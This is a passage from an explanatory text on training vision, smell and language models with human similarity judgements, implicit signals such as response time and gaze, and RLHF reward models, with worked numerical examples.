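Workers can also differ in which kind of likeness they judge. A red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, and neither answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a task with a correct answer. Workers saw the original patch and a distorted copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. The pairs that a good measure of likeness rates as closest should be the ones that people most often confuse. Measures that did well on this task also tended to do well on the forced choice, with a correlation of 0.93, so the forced-choice answers probably reflect more than each worker's arbitrary choice of what to compare.

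The measures that did best came from neural networks trained for other purposes, without any judgements of likeness. An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called features, before it produces its answer, and the distance between two patches can be measured in features instead of pixels. Averaged over all the test sets, feature distances from three classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% for agreement with people's choices. Pixel distance and two established formulas scored between 63.1% and 63.8%, and people scored 73.9%. Networks that had learned without any human labels, for instance by reassembling scrambled pictures, did about as well as the classifiers, while networks with random weights did much worse.

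Zhang and colleagues then trained the networks on the judgements themselves. When they took a network already trained on other data and learned only how much each of its features should count, its agreement with people on the output of real image-processing software rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Adjusting all of the network's weights worked better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but worse on the output of real software.

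### The odd one out and the softmax rule

To collect similarity judgements of whole objects, researchers often use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Someone who picks the cactus from a dog, a lizard and a cactus implicitly judges the dog and the lizard to be the most similar pair. People don't need to describe the pictures or use a rating scale, and the third picture gives them a reference point for comparing the other two.

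To learn from these choices, a model has to turn its similarities into probabilities. The usual method is the softmax rule. If *s* is the similarity that the model computes for a pair, then for three items *i*, *j* and *k*:

P(*i* and *j* are the closest pair) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

Here exp(*s*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. Suppose the model gives the dog and the lizard a similarity of 2, the lizard and the cactus 1, and the dog and the cactus 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the probability that people will judge that pair the closest, which makes the remaining item the odd one out. The model therefore predicts that the cactus will be the odd one out 67% of the time, the dog 24% and the lizard 9%.

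Only the differences between the similarities matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 would make the model more certain, with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human answer. With the original similarities, the loss is 0.41 if the person picks the cactus and 2.41 if the person picks the lizard. Training raises the similarity of the pair the person left together and lowers the other two, and the changes are larger when the model gave the human answer a lower probability.

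The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, describe the collection as about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. The objects can form more than a billion sets of three, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill the gaps by giving each object a position, in this case a list of 66 numbers, and adjusting the positions until they predict the choices. Each answer about the dog helps to place it relative to every other object, including many that nobody saw beside it.

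### AligNet

Positions for 1,854 objects are of limited use to a model that must handle any photograph. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced AligNet, a method for extending the human choices. It was meant to correct a weakness in standard vision models, which are fairly good at placing similar things together, such as breeds of dog, but poor at broad relations. One classifier placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because their colour, texture or background was similar.

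The method has three stages. The researchers began with a large network already trained on pictures and text, and fitted a single linear transformation of its features to soft labels, which a statistical model had estimated from the THINGS choices. A penalty kept the transformation from disrupting the relationships the network had already learned between close neighbours. The resulting "teacher" correctly predicted 61.7% of the held-out test choices.

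Guessing would get 33.3% right. No model can get a perfect score, because people disagree about which picture is the odd one out. The researchers estimated that this disagreement limits a model to 66.67% on THINGS, a limit called the noise ceiling. The teacher therefore covered about 85% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

In the second stage, the teacher replaced the human raters. The researchers used its features to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters. They then repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher compute the probability that each was the odd one out. They could make as many of these sets of three as they liked because no person had to look at them.

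The last stage trained other models, called students, to reproduce this structure. The students had originally learned from category labels, captions or images alone. The loss compared a student's three probabilities with the teacher's, and a penalty kept the student's weights near their original values. In one student, the representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and towards those of other animals.

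Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on 473 people's answers to new odd-one-out questions. Some questions compared broadly different things, and others required fine distinctions within one category. On the broad questions, the original models matched people's majority answer 36.09% to 57.38% of the time, and the AligNet versions matched it 65.70% to 68.56% of the time. On the fine distinctions, the AligNet versions reached 58.93% to 62.92%, below the human figure of 65.92%.

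The students also improved at tasks other than rating likeness. In one-shot learning, a model must classify new pictures after seeing a single labelled example of each category. AligNet training improved 32 of 40 one-shot results, which covered four models on ten datasets. A model that has learned to group lizards with animals can presumably do more with one picture of a lizard than a model that groups them with fruit. AligNet training also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as breeds of dog that the model did not train on. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

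### How a model can outscore the people it learned from

On the broad questions, the AligNet models scored 65.70% to 68.56%, above the human agreement of 61.92%. This gap comes from how the researchers calculated the two numbers, and does not show that the models are better than humans at judging what humans find similar.

They scored each model against the majority answer. To score people, they held out one participant's answer, compared it with the majority answer of the remaining participants, and repeated this for each participant. If 60% of people pick the cactus, 25% the dog and 15% the lizard, a random person agrees with the majority 60% of the time. A model that outputs "cactus" always agrees, even if it detects nothing that people miss. Individual answers contain slips, odd associations and personal habits, most of which cancel out in a majority. A model trained on many people's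 answers learns mainly what those answers have in common.

If the same model is scored against individual answers instead, it gets 60%, the highest score any fixed answer could get. The noise ceiling is a real limit in this case, but a model scored against majority answers can exceed the human figure. On questions about category boundaries, ordinary classifiers exceeded it without any training on judgements of likeness, and the best scored 93.67%, compared with 89.21% for people.

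Similarly, the 73.9% that people score on BAPPS measures how consistent they are, and a good enough model could exceed it. If four of five people prefer one copy, a model that picks that copy gets 80% credit. A person who has an 80% chance of picking it would agree with a randomly chosen answer only 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that whether judgements of likeness improve a vision model depends on what the judgements are about. They trained several well-known models on NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 sets of three computer-generated images. Each set has a reference image and two variations, and people chose the variation closer to the reference. The three images show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour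 or the number of objects. The dataset keeps only sets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

This training improved the models on several tasks. The trained versions did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth, and 16 of 20 on dividing a picture into regions. They were also better at matching a customer's snapshot of a garment to the shop's photograph of it, and one combination of models put the right garment first in 23.4% of searches, up from 13.5%. The gain in counting is surprising because nobody had asked the raters to count. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the number of objects influenced the raters' choices, since many of the NIGHTS images differ in how many objects they show.

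The training did not help with standard image classification, and it made the models worse at fine-grained distinctions, where two pictures can look very alike but belong to different categories. Using the same number of examples from THINGS instead made counting and garment matching worse, while using BAPPS made little difference. The researchers suspect that THINGS is too abstract for these tasks, since its questions compare, for example, an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and that the noise and blur in BAPPS are too superficial.

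AligNet started from THINGS and still produced widespread gains, but the two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Muttenthaler and colleagues added penalties to preserve what the models had already learned, used a teacher model to extend the human choices to ImageNet, and tested mostly classification, which depends on categories. Sundaram and colleagues trained on the THINGS choices directly and tested tasks that depend on layout and number. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most. The practical lesson for developers is to collect judgements about the aspects of a picture that the task depends on.

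### Rating sounds and smells

Choosing between items is slow when there are many of them and each takes time to judge. With a rating scale, people judge one item at a time. For example, listeners commonly rate a synthetic voice from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent, and developers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. But people use scales differently. One listener may give a voice a 3 and another may give it a 4, even if both would rank a set of voices in the same order.

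Smell poses a further difficulty because no instrument can reliably measure how something smells to people. A sound's frequency largely determines its pitch, but molecules with nearly the same structure can smell quite different, and dissimilar ones can smell alike. In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (*Science*, 2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a molecule's smell from its structure. The network takes a description of the molecule's atoms and bonds and outputs a score for each of many words, such as "creamy" or "grassy". They trained it on about 5,000 molecules already described in two flavour and fragrance databases.

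To test the network, the researchers trained a panel of people to describe smells using 55 words, each taught with pictures and a reference smell. Only those who described 20 common smells sensibly and consistently in repeated tests could join. At least 15 panellists then smelled each of 400 new molecules twice and rated every word that applied. Individuals differed a good deal, but the panel's mean ratings were stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between repeated tests.

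After the researchers removed unsuitable samples, 323 molecules remained. For 53% of them, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. For an older method trained on the same data, the figure was 41%. Part of the network's success comes from the averaging effect described above, since an average has fewer personal quirks than one person's description. Still, the network had only a structural formula to work from, while the panellists could smell the sample.

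The network did well on words such as "garlic" (linked to sulphur compounds) and "fishy" (linked to amines). It did worst on "musk", a smell shared by at least five quite different families of molecule. The researchers also built 41 hard cases in which, of two molecules, the one closer in structure to a reference smelled less like it. The network got half of these right, while the older method got 19%.

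Some of the panel's ratings correctly described the sample but not the molecule on its label, because a contaminant caused the smell. One sample, for example, smelled buttery because it contained traces of diacetyl. The researchers analysed 50 samples, deliberately including suspicious ones, and found that contaminants caused the smell in 15 of them. They removed 32 molecules with known or suspected contamination from the test.

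Another limit is that the network predicts an average person's description, although people differ in what they can smell. It also ignores concentration and cannot predict how a mixture will smell. Several of the researchers joined Osmo, a company that is commercialising the technology. They have not released the network's code or all of the test molecules, which makes independent checks harder. A follow-up paper, *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, applied the network's internal map of smells to 16 datasets from several species and found that it predicted responses to odours well in nearly all of them. The map therefore seems to capture something about smell itself, beyond the words people use to describe it.

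### Human-like structure without judgements of likeness

Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that networks could match human judgements of likeness fairly well without being trained on them. More recent work extends this result considerably and raises the question of whether such judgements are worth collecting for training.

Mehta and Bonner trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into as few as eight classes instead of the usual 1,000. To create the classes, they took the features of an existing network, found the direction in which the pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the midpoint, with half on each side. Doing the same for the next two directions gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. They then trained a new network from scratch on these classes and checked whether it ranked pairs of THINGS objects from most to least alike in the same order as people.

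The eight-class network matched the human order better than every large pretrained model in the comparison and better than a network trained on all 1,000 categories, which it beat on 82% of the individual objects. Even networks trained on 1% of the pictures, with similarly coarse classes, beat a 1,000-category network trained on all of them. Learning to tell 120 breeds of dog apart apparently makes a network sensitive to small differences, while people comparing a dog, a cake and a lorry go mostly by broad category.

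People may still have contributed indirectly. The best classes came from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures, and captions reflect human ideas about what belongs together. But the researchers report similar general trends with classes from DINOv3, which learned from images alone. They also wrote eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. This took some human judgement, but far less than making 4.7 million choices. A network trained on the handmade classes also beat the 1,000-category network, though not the one trained on CLIP's classes.

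Captions may be enough to teach a model quite detailed perceptual structure. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) showed models that handle both pictures and text every pair from a set of 360 photographs of rocks, and asked them to rate how alike each pair was from 1 to 9. From the 64,620 ratings, they built a map in which similar rocks lie close together. The directions on the map corresponded well to qualities that people had rated separately, including lightness, grain size and shininess. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red or green hue. The correlation for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers added two more dimensions to the map.

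They then used the map to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would classify 120 examples. Maps from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 gave better predictions than a map made from human ratings, but the human map was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. The result shows that a model's ratings can replace a sparse set of human ratings, though a fuller set of human ratings might well have given better predictions than the models' ratings did.

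How a network learns also affects how closely it matches human judgements. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained versions of one network that differed only in the balance between learning to sort pictures into categories and learning what pictures in general look like. On each of six tests, including the BAPPS patches and judgements of gloss, the versions closest to people had learned a mixture of the two. No version had trained on the human judgements in the tests.

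All of these studies needed some human judgements. Without the THINGS choices, Mehta and Bonner could not have known that eight classes worked better than 1,000. But this only justifies collecting enough judgements for a test, which can be far fewer than a training set requires.

Sundaram and colleagues offer a stronger reply, having also tried training without human judgements. They took two pictures from one ImageNet category and one from another, and treated the first two as the more similar pair. Training on these sets made little difference to counting or garment matching, while training on the same number of human choices from NIGHTS improved both. Category labels can supply the broad structure of how people judge similarity, but they don't record that two pictures of the same thing differ in pose or number.

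Likeness also changes with context, which fixed positions cannot represent. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities chose the dog as the odd one out, grouping the canoe and the cart as vehicles. People who could also see a picture of a deer chose the canoe, because the deer drew their attention to the animals. The researchers used human choices made in such contexts to train a model to adjust its similarities to the context picture. This improved its odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored the context, and it helped even with models that AligNet had already adjusted.

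Models of smell still have to start from people's descriptions. Lee and colleagues listed about 500,000 molecules that probably have an odour, most of which no one has ever made, and estimated that their panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to describe them all. The network can describe them without a panel, but it first had to learn from people's descriptions of 5,000 molecules.

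## Signals people give without stating a judgement: timing, gaze and brain activity

When someone picks the odd one out of three pictures, a developer can, with little extra effort, record how long they took, which parts of the pictures they looked at most and whether they frowned, along with their answer. To train on these records, the developer has to assume something about what they mean, for instance that people answer slowly when a question is hard.

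### Response time as a measure of difficulty

A rater may recognise an object at once or only after several seconds, but an ordinary label doesn't record the difference. In 2014, Scheirer and colleagues used such differences to train a face detector. Visitors to the website TestMyBrain.org decided whether images contained a face, and some of the images were noisy or had part of the face hidden. The detector's penalties during training depended on how people had done. *Informing Machine Perception With Psychophysics* (Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first loss function to use crowdsourced measurements from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates sensations to the physical stimuli that cause them.

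Dulay and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. They ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 1,000 people in each. Every participant saw 100 pairs of images and said whether the two showed the same symbol. In the first experiment, people answered with a mouse. In the second, they pressed keys and had instructions to be both quick and accurate. The third added blurred images, and the fourth noisy ones. Three to five people judged each pair, and each image received the average response time of its hardest pair. When the network named a character wrongly, the loss became

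loss = −log(*p*) × *c* × (*m* − *r*)

where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct character, *r* is the human response time for the image, *m* is the longest response time in the data and *c* is a constant, set at 0.5. Suppose *m* is 5 seconds and the network gives the correct character a probability of 0.2, for an ordinary loss of 1.6. If people needed one second, the loss doubles to 3.2. If they needed four, it halves to 0.8. (The researchers rescaled their times first, but seconds keep the example simple.) The network therefore pays most for mistakes that people would find easy to avoid.

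This raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with the times from the first experiment and by up to 8 points with the others. Measuring difficulty by people's accuracy instead of their speed rarely helped much. The researchers did not train a network on shuffled times, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the times themselves rather than from reweighting the examples.

The opposite weighting, in which hard images count for more, can also work. Dulay and colleagues suggest it as an alternative, and earlier research on transcribing old manuscripts tried loss functions of both kinds. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has become more like a person. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) aimed more directly at making the network resemble people. It used a network that can stop and answer at any of several exits, and added a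 loss that trained the network's response time on each image to mimic the human one.

### Response time as a measure of preference

A person who prefers one picture to another reveals which is better, but not by how much. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, recover the missing strength from the time the choice took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up in the person's mind, with random wobbles, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The larger the difference in value between the options, *r*, the faster it builds. With the thresholds set at +1 and −1, the model gives

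P(person picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*r*))

average time = tanh(*r*) / *r*

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 as *r* grows. If *r* is 2, the person picks the better option 98% of the time, and if *r* is 4, almost always. It would take a great many choices to tell these two cases apart. But the average time falls from 0.48 to 0.25, which is easy to detect. The two formulas combine neatly: if a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then *r* is the average choice divided by the average time.

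Sawarni and colleagues built a loss function on this relation and designed it so that small errors in estimating the average time have little effect on the estimate of *r*. It beat a standard loss that used choices alone, but all the response times were simulated. In the most realistic test, an existing model scored pairs of pictures, and the drift-diffusion formula turned the scores into choices and times, so the data were certain to fit the theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the drift-diffusion model, to prove that response times let a system adapt to a new person's preferences in cases where choices alone cannot. This proof, too, depends on people behaving as the model assumes.

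*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also tested real response times. Its method trains a reward model, which predicts the outputs people will prefer, to score two outputs further apart when the rater chose quickly. It compares times only within one rater's answers, so that a naturally slow person doesn't appear to have weak preferences. With simulated times, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. With real times from MultiPref, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers by 227 crowd workers, it performed poorly. Ranking comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked much better, and improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were useless because they included the time workers spent rating the strength of each preference, filling in categories and writing justifications.

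### Where people look

A model can learn which parts of an image matter from maps of where people look. The best-known early collection, ClickMe, came from an online game in which players used a mouse to paint the parts of a picture most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues published nearly half a million of these maps in 2019. Their network computed its own attention map, and an added loss term penalised the distance between that map and the players'. This made the network more accurate and its visual features more like the ones people use. Because the players painted deliberately, a ClickMe map is closer to an elicited judgement than to an eye movement.

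Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. They gave a large model each picture and question, along with the person's fixations (the points where their eyes rested), and it wrote reasoning in which every step referred to a location. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate this reasoning.

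Requiring the large model to write a step for every fixation lowered the smaller model's score on six benchmarks to 55.9%, compared with 64.2% when the large model wrote the texts without gaze data. Under the same requirement, fixations from unrelated trials gave almost the same score, 55.8%, so using the right person's gaze made little difference to accuracy. The best result, 65.3%, came from treating the fixations as suggestions that the large model could ignore or add to. This small advantage disappeared after further training with rewards for correct answers, when the versions with and without gaze both reached 68.8%.

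Gaze had a lasting effect on where the model pointed. After the further training, 84.1% of the locations it cited were on or near the thing it was describing, compared with 79.8% for the version without gaze. A language model judged this, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 87% to 90% of the time. Sarch and colleagues think complete imitation fails because people's eye movements partly reflect limits that the model doesn't share. A person who has forgotten the colour of a line on a chart looks back at the legend, while the model still has the whole image available.

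Eye movements over text can also feed a reward model. Measuring them for every answer would be expensive, so a method called GazeReward uses a separate model to predict how long readers would look at each word, and gives these predictions to the reward model along with the text. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refined this by spreading each word's reading time over its neighbours, because readers of English take in three or four letters to the left of the point they are looking at and about 15 to the right. On one dataset, accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose from 68.4% with the original GazeReward to 74.7% in one setting, but the gain was less than two points in two others. Nobody had tracked the eyes of the people whose preferences were being predicted, so the gaze data were only predictions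 about readers in general and cannot show what a particular reader thought of a particular answer.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 Mechanical Turk workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice, often seeing two answers side by side. Models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the recordings, including how long people spent on each answer and how far down they read, reached 64%. Without the gaze data it reached 63%, and without the mouse data 61%.

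The researchers then trained eight small language models to favour the answers each predictor had picked, and another language model scored the results out of ten. Training on the text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on the mouse-based ones raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the latter gain to 0.19, probably because webcam tracking is noisy and the predictor had learned some of the noise. Mouse data is informative largely because people have to scroll to finish a long answer and tend to finish the ones they like.

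### Faces and brains

People's reactions can also serve as a reward. In the EMPATHIC study (2020), Cui and colleagues filmed people's faces while they watched an agent play a simple driving game badly. The researchers knew which events in the game were good and bad, so they could train a network to estimate the reward from a viewer's expression. The agent then improved its play using live reactions, and the same network could help judge how well a robot arm performed a different task. The method depends on people reacting alike to similar events, and they don't always, because people may smile at a ridiculous failure as readily as at a success.

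Brain signals can also serve as training signals. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic change in voltage, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. In 2015, Iturrate and colleagues had twelve people watch devices, including a robot arm, move towards or away from a target. Software detected the error signals and passed them to a learning algorithm as negative rewards, and the devices learned to reach the targets without anyone pressing a button. The signal shows only that something went wrong, not what the device should have done.

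Recorded brain activity can also serve as a training signal. In 2018, Fong, Scheirer and Cox used a variant of the response-time method. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to measure how clearly the brain's response to a picture identified its category. They then penalized an image classifier more for mistakes on pictures whose category was clearer from the brain response. This produced large gains for classifiers built on older, hand-designed image features and smaller gains for those built on neural networks. Another approach shapes the model's internal representations by adding a term to the loss that rewards it for representing two pictures similarly when they evoke similar brain activity.

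*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that approach. Eight people whose brains had been scanned while they looked at thousands of photographs also arranged 100 of the photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together. The similarities between photographs in each person's brain activity had a correlation of only about 0.15 with those in that person's arrangement. The researchers then used the arrangements to correct models that predict brain activity. Some of the mismatch is noise in the scans, since predicted brain activity matched the arrangements slightly better than measured activity did. But for training a model to judge similarity as people do, asking people is cheaper than scanning them and, at present, more accurate.

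### Whether reactions are more truthful than answers

People can misunderstand a question or give the answer they think is expected. Reactions they don't notice are harder to fake and avoid some effects of wording, but other features of the set-up affect them just as much. In the recordings by Chang and colleagues, people focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand answer they focused on the area around the end of the first line and the start of the next ones. The layout changed where people looked, whatever they thought of the answers.

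Response times have similar problems. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of human votes on small, blurred pictures, people answered by clicking one of ten names arranged around the picture. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) points out that finding the name and moving the mouse probably took about a second of the typical one- to two-second response time. Twelve of the recorded times were negative, so they must be errors.

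Even an accurately measured response time is ambiguous. A slow answer may mean that the question was hard or that the rater was tired or interrupted, and a fast one may come from a careless rater or a very good one. When people compared pairs of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the answers of one suspiciously fast rater, who turned out to be a professional reader and had worked at a steady pace. They needed information about the person to interpret the time. Gaze is also ambiguous, since people look for a long time both at sentences they admire and at sentences they can't follow.

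Developers usually settle what a reaction means by comparing it with something more explicit. Chang and colleagues trained their predictor on the workers' stated preferences, so mouse movements counted as approval only because they accompanied stated approval. Language models trained on the mouse-based predictions improved by 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 for those trained on the stated preferences themselves. This may be because the predictor smoothed out some random error in individual answers and supplied a degree of confidence for each choice, which the training used and the workers' plain choices lacked. That explanation is likelier than mouse movements revealing preferences more truthfully than the workers' statements did.

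Reactions are therefore most useful as a supplement to answers. They can indicate which labels to trust or how strong a preference is, if the task is simple enough for the timing to be informative.

### Consent to signals given unknowingly

Chang and colleagues cite research showing that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Nearly everyone on a computer moves a mouse, so companies have a reason to collect mouse movements instead. The workers in Chang and colleagues' study agreed to be recorded, and the researchers stored no video and removed the workers' identifiers before releasing the data. The researchers warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's mouse movements, or even their eye movements, without asking.

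People who are asked a question can refuse to answer or correct their answer later, but people whose scrolling is treated as an answer can do neither unless they leave the site. Agreeing to a long privacy policy hardly solves this, because a user may accept that a site logs mouse movements without knowing that lingering over a paragraph will count as approval. The same recording may also support guesses that the user never considered, such as whether they are tired or have difficulty reading.

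Telling people exactly how their reactions will be used is the fair thing to do, but it can change those reactions. Paid raters have a particular reason to adjust theirs, because companies such as Mercor already track their contractors' time. A rater who suspects that slow answers look like idleness will hurry through the hard items, where an unhurried response time would be most informative.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU that used its raters' facial expressions as a reward signal would probably violate this ban. The ban is less likely to cover a system that predicts from a customer's scrolling which of two answers she preferred, because a preference between two texts is not obviously an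 emotion and the customer is not at work.

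## Choosing the better answer: preferences and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots, raters say which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is needed because a system may have to try an enormous number of outputs before it improves, more than any team of raters could judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people compared two examples more consistently than they scored them one at a time. They also noted that people can recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate themselves.

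### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Answer B gives the same times after a paragraph on the history of the egg timer. A rater sees the question and both answers, and picks A.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes the question with answer A and computes a score, *r*ᴀ, then does the same with answer B to get *r*ʙ. To turn the two scores into a prediction, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It is the softmax rule from the odd-one-out task with two options instead of three:

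P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*ᴀ) / [exp(*r*ᴀ) + exp(*r*ʙ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the model predicts that A will win 73% of the time. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If 75% of raters choose A, the odds are three to one and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

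The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice:

loss = −log P(A preferred to B)

Here the loss is 0.31. If the rater had picked B, it would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, just as it adjusted the similarities in the odd-one-out task.

The formula puts all answers to a question on one scale. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, it has to predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, whatever they actually choose. It also gives A and B the same score gap when everyone slightly prefers A as when three quarters of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

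Once the reward model has learned from enough comparisons, the chatbot starts to train. It writes an answer to a new question, the reward model scores it without any human judgement, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable, as it did with the drafts of the bicycle advertisement. Most early projects used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the chatbot.

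Developers also subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = *r* − *β* × log [*π*(answer) / *π*₀(answer)]

Here *π* is the chatbot's current probability of giving the answer, *π*₀ is its probability before this stage of training, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot has become 20 times as likely to write answer A, the logarithm is about 3.0. With *β* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces A's score of 1.2 to a total reward of 0.9. Averaged over the chatbot's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty discourages the chatbot from giving every user the same kind of high-scoring answer. It also keeps the chatbot close to the kinds of text that raters compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

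### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. An average comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. The Atari programs used 5,500 comparisons and had mixed results. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips of the game were hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring, using 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

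Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with raters choosing the best of four outputs. The researchers themselves agreed on only about 60% of these choices; guessing would have produced 25%. They also warned that testing a model with the raters who trained it shows only whether the model suits those raters, not whether they judged the right thing.

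That warning applied here, because raters in this line of work had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained their raters closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters and researchers agreed. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those supplied by the posts' own writers 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries, 43% of the time.

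InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method to almost any request. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for the system to imitate, and then to rank between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking were far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases. They solved the problem by training on all the pairs from one ranking at once.

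The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers also trained the reward model on four fifths of the contractors and tested it on the rest, to see whether it had learned more than the habits of its own raters. It predicted the choices of contractors it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the others with 69.6%. The highest accuracy possible on such a test depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean that the more popular answer gets about 84% of the votes, and a perfect predictor would score 84%. If raters were evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, a perfect predictor would score about 73%, and the reward model was already close to that.

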